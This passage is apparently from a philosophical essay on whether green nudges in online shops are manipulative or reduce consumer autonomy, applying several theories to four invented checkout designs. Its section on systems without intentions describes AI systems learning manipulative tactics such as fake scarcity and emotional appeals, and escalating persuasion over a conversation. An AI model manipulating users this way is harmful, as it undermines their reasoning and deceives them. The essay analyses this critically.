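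The word "sufficiently" makes this definition flexible and lets Sunstein treat manipulation as a matter of degree. Someone signing a mortgage needs more opportunity to reflect than someone choosing a delivery option for a kettle. But people cannot use the definition to settle a disputed case until they agree on how much deliberation the choice deserves. Klenk adds that many influences don't try to engage deliberation and are still innocent, because people often have good reason to act without reflecting. A shout of "Look out!" is an example.

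Sunstein holds that nudges can be manipulative but need not be, and he devotes two chapters of the book to nudging without manipulation.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. On his definition, a manipulator meets two conditions:

- The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- The manipulator disregards whether this method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

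The second condition concerns the method, not the outcome. A salesman may be rightly convinced that a car would suit a customer, but still manipulate the customer by using flattery because it sells cars, whether or not it reveals anything about the car. The definition also covers Zaire's case, since the advertisers don't care whether their pictures of babies show her a reason to have one.

The interview suit is also a problem for Klenk's definition. Most applicants wear one because it makes a good impression, without caring whether it reveals a reason to hire them, so they would count as manipulators. So would many parents of small children and, as Klenk points out, designers who nudge people for their own good by whatever method works best. Klenk accepts these results because he intends his definition to be morally neutral, and he suspects that careless influence is often permissible. A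 critic who adopts his definition must therefore argue separately that a manipulative nudge is wrong.

### The four designs under the five definitions

These philosophers' definitions can be applied to the invented shop, though they have not discussed it. Suppose that design A's emissions figure is accurate and in ordinary type, that design C's box is easy to see, and that the extra euro pays for cleaner delivery. Design D appears twice in the table because its sentence about other buyers may be based on the shop's sales records or, as in the coffee and hotel experiment, on no data.

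| Manipulation is influence that... | A: emissions figure | B: green badge | C: preselected delivery | D: with sales records | D: with no data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bypasses or subverts reason (Wilkinson) | No | If the colour alone sways the buyer | If the buyer leaves it out of inertia | If the buyer only wants to fit in | Yes |
| is hidden and exploits weaknesses (Susser and co-authors) | No | No | No | Only if the shop secretly targets conformists | Yes |
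| causes a mistake (Noggle) | No | If the difference in emissions is trivial | Yes, a minor case | If the buyer gives it too much weight | Yes |
| does not sufficiently engage deliberation (Sunstein) | No | Slightly | To some degree | Slightly | Yes |
| disregards whether it reveals reasons (Klenk) | If the shop cares only about sales | If the shop cares only about sales | If the shop cares only about sales | If the shop cares only about sales | Yes |

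Design D is manipulative under all five definitions when no data support its sentence. A buyer who trusts the sentence may form a false belief, can't easily discover that it has no basis, and then reasons from a bad premise. Ordinary standards of honesty already rule this out, so objecting to it doesn't require a theory of manipulation.

When the sentence is true, whether it is manipulative can depend on who sees it. Faraoni warns that an AI system can learn how strongly a person responds to other people's opinions. If the shop shows the sentence only to visitors whose past behaviour suggests that they follow the crowd, it influences them in a way they cannot easily discover.

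The definitions differ more sharply on Design C. The tick is in plain view, so the influence isn't hidden. But Noggle's reasoning about the cafeteria also applies, because the tick makes greener delivery easier to choose without pointing to any benefit. The shop could answer this objection by stating the option's cost and carbon dioxide savings beside the box. That would give buyers a reason to choose it, though it wouldn't help those who never look at the box.

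Under Noggle's test, design B's badge can be innocent in one product category and manipulative in another, depending on how much the products' emissions differ. Suppose the median kettle causes 50 kilograms of emissions. A kettle at 49 kilograms gets a badge and one at 51 gets none, so a difference of about 4% looks like the difference between a green product and an ordinary one. If the two kettles instead cause 30 and 70 kilograms, the badge draws attention to a much more important difference.

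On Klenk's definition, whether a page is manipulative depends mostly on how the shop chose its design. A shop that runs A/B tests on all the designs and keeps whichever sells most has disregarded whether the winner reveals reasons, even if the winner is the plain emissions figure. Another shop that chose the same figure because it wants buyers to know about emissions would not be manipulating anyone. An outsider applying the definition would have to find out how the shop made its decision.

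### Whether the reworded facts worked through reasons

The coffee and hotel experiment seems to support the critics. If plain facts had no clear effect but the same facts worded differently did, it seems that something other than reasons must have caused the difference.

That inference is premature because the experiment was too small to show that the plain facts influenced nobody, and the reworded sentences also contained extra information that a careful shopper could reasonably consider.

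Wording can also help people act on a reason they already have. A hotel guest may care about pollution and see the words "Green Key certification" without connecting the two. A sentence that connects them brings a relevant consideration to mind, perhaps without adding a new fact. By Noggle's test, this is not manipulative, provided the certificate matters as much as the sentence suggests. Because all four items in the experiment matched the participant's preferences equally well, the participant could sensibly choose between them for even a small reason.

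A better test would be to remove the reason to treat the hotel's popularity as a sign of quality and see whether the effect remains. Researchers could tell some participants that most guests chose the certified hotel because every other hotel was full, so its popularity would be almost no evidence of its quality. If the sentence still raised the hotel's share of choices by as much, a desire to conform would be the likelier explanation. If the effect disappeared, people had been treating the sentence as evidence. In that case, a shop that invents such a sentence gives its customers a baseless claim to reason from rather than bypassing their reasoning.

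### The argument that green nudges are manipulation

The critics' case against green nudging can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Green nudges work through biases.
2. An influence that works through biases bypasses reason.
3. An influence that bypasses reason is manipulation.
4. Manipulation is wrong.

Therefore, green nudges are wrong.

**Premise 1** is true by definition if we follow Hausman and Welch and define nudges by the flaws in people's thinking that they use. But then design A is not a nudge, and the argument doesn't apply to it. Siipi observes that only some nudges use these flaws under the 2008 definition. A single nudge can also work in several ways. One buyer may keep a default because they read it as advice, and another because changing it is a nuisance. We can't tell from sales figures alone how many buyers had each reason.

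Premise 2 has drawn two replies. The more common one is that choice architecture is unavoidable, so a nudge adds nothing new. The other, given in Naked Capitalism, is that people may not lose their autonomy every time they act without thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good counterexample to the first reply's assumption that unavoidable influence excuses deliberate influence. Passengers in a packed subway car can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival job candidate out of the door just as it closes. The philosopher Thomas Douglas argues that if nudges are harmless because they merely replace one influence with a similar one, the same defence would excuse a neurochemical intervention that seems plainly wrong.

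The philosopher Neil Levy goes further and argues that most nudges don't bypass reason. He counts a mental process as reasoning if its function is to respond appropriately to reasons, even if it is fast or unconscious. People tend to read a default, or the way someone frames a choice, as an implicit recommendation. Following a recommendation is often rational, especially for someone who is tired, busy or poorly informed.

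Levy discusses a study in which lung specialists decided whether a patient should have a CT scan. When the decision was theirs alone, 54% ordered one. When they learned that a scan was already on order, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers called this a bias because they held that only clinical information should count. Levy answers that another doctor's decision is itself evidence about what the patient needs. The same reasoning applies to social norms, since what most buyers chose can be evidence of what is worth buying.

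Levy accepts that these processes can go wrong. Candidates at the top of a ballot paper win extra votes even when officials draw the order by lot, so that a candidate's position is no recommendation. He also accepts that a designer can exploit the process by supplying bad reasons, much as a liar does. The tick in design C, for example, recommends something worthless if both kinds of parcel travel in the same diesel van.

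His reply also does not fully cover design C. A default can be a recommendation only to people who notice it, and a buyer who overlooks the box pays the extra euro without receiving any advice. Another objection is that the argument proves too much, because on its most plausible reading, giving people some drugs without their consent would also count as giving them reasons.

Premises 2 and 3 both use the phrase "bypasses reason", but it has to mean something different in each for both to be plausible. Premise 2 is plausible if the phrase means relying on quick, automatic judgement, as badges and defaults often do. But graphic health warnings and wearing a suit to an interview also bypass reason in that sense, so they would be manipulation under premise 3. Premise 3 is plausible if the phrase means shutting out reasoning altogether, as subliminal advertising is imagined to do, but a visible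 badge or a tick that one click removes doesn't shut out reasoning.

Critics can repair the argument by adopting Hanna's view that manipulation, or at least some of it, involves intentionally using nonrational means that make the target's deliberation worse. They would then have to show that each nudge makes buyers deliberate worse than they would without it. That may be hard if the alternative is a page sorted by profit margin.

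The repair also misses some manipulation. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well while being nudged, since many mental shortcuts are good rules and people can drop them when they see a better way to reason. But a designer who can predict this good reasoning can use it to lead people toward the designer's own ends. A shop might give only accurate facts but choose them so that any sensible buyer will pick the kettle with the highest profit margin.

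**Premise 4** is false if it means that manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Most philosophers would accept this exception. Some of them hold that manipulation always counts against an action but can be outweighed, so the interrogator should still prefer an honest method if one would work. Others hold that there is only a presumption against manipulation, which can disappear completely, as it does for a feint in football.

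In *Manipulation As Theft*, Sunstein (2022) gives two explanations of why manipulation is morally wrong. The first, from Kant, is that it insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The second, based on welfare, is that it replaces a person's judgement about their own life with that of an outsider who knows less about it. The Kantian explanation applies to a green nudge whoever benefits, but the welfare explanation is weaker when the nudge protects other people, because shoppers have no special knowledge of how carbon dioxide affects strangers.

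Some philosophers reject even the presumption that manipulation is wrong. Shlomo Cohen defines manipulation so broadly that it includes the small, well-meant tactics that put a nervous guest at ease, and concludes that it isn't even typically bad. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that wrongful cases are wrong because they infringe some other right. A critic of green badges who accepted her view would have to name the right that the badges infringe.

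None of the five definitions refers to the manipulator's ultimate goal, so manipulation for the sake of the climate is still manipulation. A good goal may help to justify it, as Noggle suggests for the cafeteria, but that is a separate question. Keeping the two questions separate guards against a danger that Siipi describes. No sharp line divides nudges that are justified well enough from those that aren't, and people who design nudges for a living get used to each small step. A team that starts with a prominent preselected box might later shrink the text beside it and then move the price to another page, reassured each time that the cause is good.

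### Manipulation by a system without intentions

The argument so far has assumed that somebody intends the influence. But an AI system that has learned to sell low-emission products with countdown timers and appeals to parenthood may have no intentions, and its operator may never have thought of either tactic. On some definitions, its influence would then not be manipulative. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* sets out Noggle's earlier view, on which a manipulator intentionally makes someone's attitudes conform less closely to norms that the manipulator endorses. A system that endorses no norms cannot manipulate anyone in this sense.

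Even when the influence comes from a person, manipulation doesn't seem to require a clear intention to mislead. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks show her too little attention. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan's behaviour looks manipulative even though she doesn't consciously intend to cause guilt. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough for a manipulator to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how they bring it about.

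The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several ways to classify a system that tries out page designs and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. Philosophers could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional. They could also keep it and either deny that the system manipulates anyone or say that it does so only in a looser sense. They could apply Klenk's definition to the system itself, although it is debatable whether a system can disregard reasons if it cannot care about them. Or they could call the system manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent manipulation.

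Looking to the people in charge works well for a shop. Managers who tell a system to raise green sales by any available means want a result and are reckless about the method, which is all Baron requires. They can't excuse a fake countdown by pointing out that nobody wrote it. The approach is less helpful when the designers took reasonable care and the system found a manipulative tactic anyway, because shoppers face the same pressure even though no person has manipulated them.

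El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, avoid the problem by defining manipulative outputs instead of manipulative agents. An output from a generative AI system is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to shape, reinforce or change the user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- It does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
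- It is likely to damage the user's independence of thought or the quality of the user's decision.

A false message that only two kettles are left meets all three conditions, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. An accurate emissions figure meets only the first. The third condition matters for green badges and defaults because a shortcut need not do any damage if it leads people to a decision they would also have reached by thinking it over. An auditor can apply this definition without knowing what anyone intended, but needs evidence about how users react to judge what an output is "likely" to do.

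El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence for exercise and shame a client about their body in the same conversation. AI systems make the separation harder because they can adapt to each reply, influence people gradually over a long exchange, and hold far more conversations than humans can review. A shopping assistant might begin with a kettle's emissions and, when the customer hesitates, mention the world their children will inherit. An auditor who checked each sentence separately might find nothing wrong.

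## Autonomy: consumers' own ends and their own reasoning

Critics often object that green nudging reduces consumers' autonomy, whether or not it counts as manipulation. Autonomy means governing one's own choices, but people in this debate use the word for at least three different things:

- Freedom to pick another option: the shopper can still choose standard delivery or the cheaper kettle.
- Acting on ends one endorses: the purchase fits what the shopper cares about on reflection.
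- Control over one's own reasoning: the shopper's own weighing of the options leads to the purchase.

In their 2020 survey of the ethics of nudging, Schmidt and Engelen draw similar lines between freedom of choice, "volitional autonomy" and "rational agency".

In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, the philosopher David Enoch distinguishes two kinds of autonomy, and a person can have one without the other. Non-alienation is living by one's deep commitments, and sovereignty is having the final say. In Enoch's example, a dieter gives in to a dessert. He has sovereignty because nobody forces him, but he acts against a commitment he cares about deeply. If his son takes the dessert away, the dieter keeps to his diet but no longer has the final say.

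The table below applies the three senses to the invented shop, again on the assumption that the figures and badges are accurate and the box is easy to see.

| Design | Freedom to pick another option | Acting on endorsed ends | Control over reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: emissions figure | No threat | No threat | Helps, by supplying a fact |
| B: green badge | No threat | At risk if the colour sways a buyer who doesn't care about emissions | The shop's cut-off replaces the buyer's own comparison |
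| C: preselected delivery | Reduced for buyers who overlook the box | At risk for buyers who would rather keep the euro | Missing for buyers who never consider the choice |
| D: with sales records | No threat | At risk if the buyer follows the crowd against his or her own priorities | Depends on whether the buyer weighs the sentence as evidence |
| D: with no data | No threat | At risk for any buyer who believes the sentence | Undermined by a baseless claim |

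Designs A, B and D don't remove an option or make it harder to choose, so any objection to them must concern consumers' ends or reasoning. Only design C can affect options, ends and reasoning, because some buyers will miss even a conspicuous box. Buyers can still choose any kettle when design D shows them a made-up sentence, which is a good reason to doubt that keeping options open is enough to respect their autonomy.

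### How easy it must be to say no

Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, argues that an influence must keep every option available to preserve freedom of choice, but that this is not enough. In one experiment he uses as an example, an investigator led participants to believe, falsely, that they had loved asparagus the first time they tried it. Afterwards they wanted asparagus more and would pay more for it. Other vegetables were no harder to get, but the investigator had gained considerable control over what participants chose.

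Saghai therefore adds that someone who doesn't want to go along with the influence must be able to resist it easily, with practically no effort. To do so, they must be able to notice the pressure and stop themselves from acting on it. Time pressure, stress, fatigue, distraction and deception all weaken these abilities. Saghai uses the word "prod" for an influence that, like a nudge, keeps all options open and works through quick, shallow thinking, but is hard to resist. The asparagus experiment is a prod. He also says that a medicine advertisement is not a nudge if it shows butterflies and happy people while a monotonous voice reads out the side effects.

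By this test, design C can be a nudge at one checkout and a prod at another. A buyer at a desk who sees the price beside the ticked box can easily refuse. If the shop puts the same box under a countdown clock on the fifth screen of a phone checkout, refusing still takes one click, but the buyer is much less likely to think of doing so.

For design D, the truth of the sentence matters. Saghai discusses a campaign that accurately told students in Montana that 81% of them had four or fewer drinks a week. He calls it a nudge. He says students could not easily resist a version with inflated numbers, because they expect the authorities to be truthful. Later in the paper he leaves the accurate campaign off his list of genuine nudges, so his view of social norms isn't entirely clear.

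For Saghai, an influence is easy to resist if an average member of the target group can easily resist it. Sales figures alone can't show whether customers could easily have rejected a default, because those who keep it may be content with it. Some of the Energiedienst customers who stayed on the green tariff presumably wanted it. A shop could learn more by asking a sample of buyers beforehand whether they would pay a euro for greener delivery, and then counting how many of those who said no paid it anyway.

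The average person is also a poor standard for personalised systems, because a system may have learned to show a message only to the few people who can't resist it, even if most people could.

### Helping people buy what they already want

Defenders of green nudging can argue that it sometimes increases autonomy. *Algorithmic Sustainability or Algorithmic Excess?* (2026) notes that many consumers express concern about the environment but don't consistently buy accordingly, a pattern known as the attitude–behaviour gap. Suppose a shopper wants to cut her emissions but has forgotten about delivery by the time she reaches the checkout. Design C gets her what she wanted, so she acts on her own ends more fully than she would if standard delivery were preselected.

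Saghai calls this facilitating, as opposed to countering what someone wants or shaping the preferences of someone who has none. A single default can affect different people in different ways. A health plan that supplies generic drugs unless patients ask for a brand helps those who would like generics but don't know their names, and works against those who prefer the brand.

How well this defence works depends on why people don't buy green products. A default or a reminder can help those who forget, and an emissions figure can help those who lack information. But people who find greener products too expensive have a reason for not buying them, and steering them towards those products anyway doesn't obviously serve their ends. Survey answers may also overstate how much people care.

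In the T-shirt experiment by Horneber and colleagues, most shoppers accepted the offer to sort by sustainability, but their purchases were not clearly greener. The greenest shirts were easy to find but cost more. The defence is therefore stronger for designs A and B than for design C, where the shop would need evidence that buyers think the benefit is worth a euro.

Enoch argues that people who are steered lack full autonomy even when they get exactly what they want. He imagines keeping kosher but sometimes being tempted by bacon, which a cafeteria owner helps him resist by placing it away from eye level. He can still take the bacon, so he keeps his sovereignty, and he eats as he believes he should. But the owner is part of the explanation for why he didn't choose it. Enoch compares such cases to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by luck. To be fully autonomous, in his view, people must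 live by their commitments *because* they are in control.

Likewise, the forgetful shopper gets greener delivery largely because the shop ticked the box. For Enoch, the more of the result a nudge explains, the greater the loss of autonomy, so the most effective defaults reduce autonomy the most. He finds a small loss even in leaving his own chocolate in the department office to avoid temptation, but he doesn't infer that all such nudges are wrong. Because such losses are so common, they can hardly be a decisive objection to a pre-ticked box at checkout.

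It does give the shop a reason to prefer designs that leave more of the reasoning to the buyer. Enoch mentions a travel site that by default plays a short video with arguments for offsetting carbon emissions. The default gets visitors to watch the video, but any persuasion comes from the arguments.

### Shoppers with weak, absent or guessed values

The attitude–behaviour gap can't justify steering a shopper who doesn't want greener products. If she cares only about price, design C works against her ends. Saghai expects people in her position to resist more readily, because they tend to notice when what they are about to do conflicts with what they want. A single euro may be too small for her to notice. Managers who still want to steer her have to appeal to the harm her purchases do to other people, not to her own values.

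A shopper who cares a little about emissions is a harder case. He would like greener delivery and would also like to keep his euro, but he has never decided between them. Both ends are his own, so a shop that says he "really" wants greener delivery is deciding for him. If he has no preference either way, Saghai's test doesn't apply, because it concerns people who would want to refuse. Saghai doesn't class this kind of influence as a nudge, though he doesn't conclude that it is wrong.

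In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) observes that people partly discover their values by making decisions. If the shop left both boxes empty and asked this shopper to choose, he might find out whether cleaner delivery is worth a euro to him.

A personalised shop could try to avoid these problems by preselecting greener delivery only for visitors who seem to want it, but it would have to infer their values, most likely from their clicks. In *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) point out that engineers often treat maximising clicks and maximising relevance to the user as the same goal, although the two can diverge. When a misleading headline earns a click, the system is rewarded even if the user gains nothing. Burr and colleagues warn that, because the system learns from these responses,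 it can widen the gap between people's actions and their goals.

Green defaults can also produce misleading data. If a buyer overlooks a pre-ticked box for greener delivery, the order record looks like evidence that they prefer it, and the system may tick the box again as a result.

Defending such a system by appeal to the attitude–behaviour gap is also contradictory, because the system infers people's values from their purchases, which the gap implies are a poor guide to those values. Managers who want to help customers act on their values would have to ask them regularly what those values are. Fritzen (2023), in *AI-Nudging and Individual Autonomy*, takes autonomy to include the capacity to revise one's goals as well as to set and pursue them, so a customer's earlier answers may no longer hold.

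### Coeckelbergh's Green Leviathan

In his 2021 book *Green Leviathan*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh considers what climate nudging might become if governments used AI to do it. The book opens with a story, retold in Ritter's *Freedom in the Age of Climate Change* (2022), about an eco-activist who leaves prison after twenty years and is delighted to find that humanity has averted a climate catastrophe. But it did so by using smart technologies to control and manipulate everyone's behaviour, and the beautiful green world has become one big prison. Coeckelbergh's title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people need an all-powerful ruler, the Leviathan, to save them from a brutal state of nature.

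In *Freedom in the Anthropocene* (2023), Coeckelbergh imagines an AI system as the ruler. He compares the argument for such a ruler to that of the Grand Inquisitor in Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who wants to relieve people of the burden of free will.

Coeckelbergh acknowledges that this is science fiction, and uses it to illustrate a problem that ordinary nudging shares. Nudging preserves what Isaiah Berlin called negative freedom, the absence of interference, since nobody blocks the other options. But Coeckelbergh thinks it destroys positive freedom, or self-mastery, because somebody else decides what is good for people and then bypasses their reasoning. In the book he objects that the government treats citizens as irrational children who won't do the right thing by themselves.

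Sunstein agrees that "people should not be regarded as children", but the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in a review excerpted by The Living Library, answers that saying so is not enough. A better argument for nudging is that adults often let others arrange things for them without being childish. Someone who asks a waiter for a recommendation, or has the bank pay the rent automatically, is saving attention for other things. The charge of paternalism also applies only to nudges whose designers claim to know what is good for the shopper, and many green nudges aim to protect other people.

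In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) considers the related worry that nudging gives some people power over others, and replies that the worry doesn't apply if nudging is suitably transparent and democratically controlled. That may reassure citizens who can vote out a government's nudging programme, but customers have no vote on a private shop's checkout page. They can shop elsewhere, though this becomes harder if one AI assistant handles most of their shopping.

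Coeckelbergh's conclusion is milder than his thought experiment suggests. He writes that a combination of coercion and nudging "seems needed" to deal with climate change, and looks for a middle way between laissez-faire and authoritarian rule. Drawing on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, he proposes defining freedom as what people are actually able to do with their lives. By that standard, a shop would increase its customers' freedom by making low-emission kettles affordable or easy to compare. Design A would make them easier to compare, while design C would do neither.

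### Whether steering is unavoidable

Defenders of nudging often answer such worries with Sunstein's argument that objecting to nudging in general is pointless because choice architecture is unavoidable. For example, a checkout page has to list one delivery option first and describe both somehow, and any order and wording will affect some buyers.

Koralus accepts that some influence from defaults may be inevitable, but denies that deliberate steering is inevitable. He notes that many old cities have layouts that nobody planned. Researchers have also struggled to find framing effects that make a significant difference, so for many choices several wordings will produce roughly the same result. Not every choice needs a default, since the shop can leave both boxes empty. But a website that required a decision about everything would soon exhaust people's limited attention.

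Some philosophers argue instead that because choice architecture always influences people, designers have a greater duty to justify a nudge. On this view, managers are responsible for a layout they leave in place as well as for one they introduce, and they need to justify both. The shop's managers can't defend design C by saying that one of the boxes had to come first. A critic also can't assume that the shop's existing page, which may rank products by profit margin, needs no defence.

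Enoch adds that intention matters even if there is no neutral starting point. Suppose the cafeteria owner puts the bacon on a low shelf for no particular reason. Its position has the same causal effect as before, but usually wouldn't be worth mentioning in an explanation of what a customer ate. If the owner put it there to change what people eat, an adequate explanation would have to include that. A deliberate nudge can therefore reduce autonomy more than an accident with the same effect on sales.

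### Feeling steered and being steered

Experiments in this area usually record whether people *feel* free or manipulated, which may not match how much control they have. A buyer who believes design D's made-up sentence may feel entirely free. Another buyer may feel pushed by an accurate badge but still decide to ignore it.

Rüger, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Nudging Strategies within Conversational Agents*, compared versions of designs C and D. They asked 110 students to imagine buying a €59.99 hoodie from a shop whose chatbot led them through the checkout. Forty-seven students saw a screenshot with the sustainable delivery option already selected. The other 63 read that 76% of customers had chosen it. The students then rated, on six-point scales, how likely they were to choose standard delivery and how much they felt the chatbot had guided their decision.

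Those who read about other customers felt more guided (an average of 3.89 against 3.06) and were less inclined to choose standard delivery (3.66 against 4.48). Earlier research found that people expect a default to violate their autonomy but don't expect a social norm to. The chatbot result suggests the opposite, perhaps because people notice a sentence more easily than a tick.

Rüger and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the social norm's greater effect to the feeling of manipulation. But the students reported the feeling and their likely choice in the same questionnaire, so those who leaned toward the greener option may have concluded afterwards that the chatbot had guided them.

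The researchers measured felt manipulation with a single question about guidance, but people can also feel guided by good advice. The students made no real purchases. No group saw a checkout without a nudge, so the experiment can't show whether either design made people feel more manipulated than an ordinary page would. Even a better measure of the feeling would miss some losses of control. At a real checkout, buyers who never noticed the box in design C would have the least say in what they bought, yet they may be among those who feel least guided.

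*Algorithmic Sustainability or Algorithmic Excess?*, a preprint from July 2026, describes two experiments on AI recommendations. In a simulated shop, 412 people chose between a green product and a cheaper conventional one. Those who saw an AI recommendation chose the green product more often. They felt less in control when the recommendation referred to their own preferences and past behaviour than when its wording was generic, and people who felt less in control trusted the system less. In the other experiment, 286 people made a series of choices, and those with AI recommendations felt less autonomous as the rounds went on.

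The preprint gives no averages, effect sizes or test statistics, so these differences could be large or trivial. The first experiment is also hard to interpret. It was meant to compare four groups, with or without a recommendation and with high or low personalisation. But only the recommendation's wording was personalised, so the two groups that saw no recommendation could not differ in personalisation. At most, the experiment shows how people react when a message mentions their data. If a shop personalised its pages without saying so, customers might lose just as much control and not feel it.

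### Whether constant steering weakens judgment

Steering might also have a cumulative effect that cannot be seen in any single purchase. Schubert (2015), in *On the Ethics of Public Nudging*, argues that nudging hardly compromises autonomy, properly understood, but risks undermining people's agency, by which he means their ability to shape who they are over time.

Koralus has a similar worry about "autocomplete for life", his term for AI systems that prepare most of a person's decisions. He argues that people learn to cope with a changing world by making decisions and seeing what happens, and that they learn less if a system has already filtered their options through its own model of the world. Employees with a guaranteed final-salary pension, for example, had little need to plan, which he thinks probably left them less able to adapt when pension systems changed. Similarly, a shopper who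 has always accepted the greener default might not notice when the shop changes its delivery company and the option stops being greener. Koralus adds that personalisation makes steering harder to challenge in public, because people who see different pages have no shared experience to discuss.

Saghai, by contrast, thinks people need strong protection from outside control over major life decisions, such as those about reproduction or the end of life, but that many everyday choices need no special protection. Choosing a delivery option for a kettle is surely one of these. Koralus, too, accepts that having too many decisions can paralyse people. The disagreement is about what happens when software steers thousands of small choices, which is partly an empirical question. Researchers could give one group of shoppers green defaults for a year while another group chose for themselves, then test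 which group was better at finding the lower-emission product on a page with no defaults or badges.

Koralus would prefer AI assistants that ask questions and help people think. In the invented shop, such an assistant might tell a buyer how much carbon dioxide the greener delivery saves, ask whether that is worth a euro to her, and leave both boxes empty. A buyer in a hurry might still prefer to have a box already ticked.

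## Whether preventing environmental harm to others justifies steering

Most green nudges are not paternalistic, because they aim to protect other people. Sunstein calls them "market failure nudges", because they respond to costs that market prices leave out. In *When is green nudging ethically permissible?*, DesRoches, Fischer and colleagues (2022) quote his view that such nudges "should not be especially controversial in principle", and agree that they are easier to justify than nudges for the shopper's own benefit. A shop is still being paternalistic if it promotes an efficient refrigerator because it thinks customers neglect their electricity bills.

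Siipi and Koi (2021), in *The Ethics of Climate Nudges*, note that the person nudged benefits from a more stable climate, along with everyone else. They consider calling climate nudges "all-regarding" for this reason, but admit that the label fits badly when people lose more from a nudge than they gain. This is nearly always the case for a single purchase, since a buyer who pays a euro for greener delivery receives only a tiny share of the benefit.

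### The argument from Mill's harm principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrain people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and that their own good is not a sufficient reason. Defenders of green nudging can build on this principle:

1. Buying a high-emission product harms other people.
2. Steering buyers toward greener products reduces that harm.
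3. Preventing harm to others can justify legal restraints on what people buy.
4. Whatever justifies a legal restraint also justifies a milder influence, even one that people don't notice.
5. Private firms may act on this justification, as governments may.

Therefore, an online shop may steer its customers toward greener products.

Hardly anyone disputes that the law may restrict some purchases to protect others. The rest of the argument needs more support.

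A single purchase may not harm anyone, since climate change would continue if any one buyer stopped emitting. DesRoches and colleagues reply that this objection would count equally against every other environmental policy. That is true, but it shows only that defenders of policies such as carbon taxes need an answer too. Their more convincing reply is that a nudge targets many people jointly rather than singling anyone out. A shop that sells 100,000 kettles a year doesn't have to show that any one kettle hurts somebody. If its page moved every buyer to a model that causes ten kilograms less carbon dioxide, the total saving would be 1,000 tonnes.

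Economists price each buyer's contribution using the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. At $100 a tonne, a round figure Sunstein uses for illustration, ten kilograms cause one dollar of damage. DesRoches and colleagues count a cost as a harm only if it is more than negligible, and a dollar of damage over a kettle's life may not be. A car that emits 25 tonnes more than another causes an extra $2,500 of damage, so preventing harm is a much stronger reason to steer people buying cars than people buying kettles.

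Whether steering reduces environmental harm depends on the nudge. When researchers pooled studies of nudges and corrected for publication bias, they found no measurable average effect on behaviour. Even a nudge that changes purchases may not reduce emissions, for example if the shop puts its green badge on the wrong product. If a nudge doesn't reduce emissions, managers can't justify it as a way to prevent harm, however sincere they are.

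### From legal restraint to hidden influence

A nudge seems easier to justify than a legal ban because it doesn't remove an option. If the state may ban patio heaters, surely somebody may put a green badge on other products.

But laws and hidden influences differ in whether people can contest them, as well as in severity. People who dislike a law can find out what it forbids, argue against it, challenge it in court and vote for a party that would repeal it. They can do none of this about an influence they never notice. The police may arrest a burglar, but they may not secretly sedate him to keep him at home, even if he would prefer that to prison. Likewise, the fact that a government may tax carbon doesn't mean a shop may invent a claim about what other buyers chose, even if the claim costs buyers less than the tax would.

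Mill's principle concerns the purposes for which society may restrain people. It can be used to answer shoppers who say that their choice of kettle is nobody else's business, but not shoppers who say that the shop tricked them. The second complaint doesn't apply to an accurate emissions figure or badge, or to design C, the preselected greener delivery, when buyers see the box and its price. Shoppers can fairly make that complaint about design D, the sentence about other buyers, when no data support it, and pointing to the harm to others doesn't answer them.

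The kettle page prevents about a dollar of damage per buyer, and the shop has honest methods available. These facts weaken the defense that preventing a grave enough harm justifies even deception, as it may for an interrogator trying to find a bomb.

### Shops acting in place of governments

Mill wrote about society's power over individuals, and DesRoches and colleagues write for policymakers, but a private firm needs less permission than a government in one respect. A shop can move efficient kettles to the top of the page or stop selling patio heaters without invoking the harm principle, because shops may generally decide what to sell and how to display it.

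A firm also lacks an elected legislature's mandate to decide how much climate damage is acceptable and who should pay to prevent it. The firm may have a conflict of interest too. If a shop earns a higher margin on the greener kettle, its managers gain by overestimating the harm that the other kettle does.

The shop's right to steer therefore comes mainly from its freedom to arrange its goods, within the same limits of honesty that apply when it promotes anything else. Preventing harm to others is a good reason to use that freedom for greener products, but it doesn't permit managers to use methods that would be wrong if the aim were profit.

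### Problems special to climate nudges

Siipi and Koi analysed 129 papers on the ethics of nudging and found that only three discussed climate action. Besides the need for a non-paternalistic justification, they identify five issues that are especially important for climate nudges: climate denial, transparency, knowing which behaviour is best, justice, and whether the effects are large enough.

Some people reject climate science, and others accept it but oppose climate action. A climate nudge works against their values. Siipi and Koi answer that the nudge leaves the other options open, just as a nudge toward vegetarian food does for a committed meat-eater. However, people can use this freedom fully only if they know the nudge's purpose. Someone may welcome encouragement to cycle for their health but strongly oppose the same encouragement for the climate. Telling them about the climate purpose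 may make the nudge less effective on them.

One solution is to avoid steering people who deny climate change. According to Siipi and Koi, people's carbon footprints depend mainly on their socioeconomic status and very little on their opinions about climate, so deniers are not an especially important target. Computer models also suggest that a 25% minority can establish a new social norm, which others then follow.

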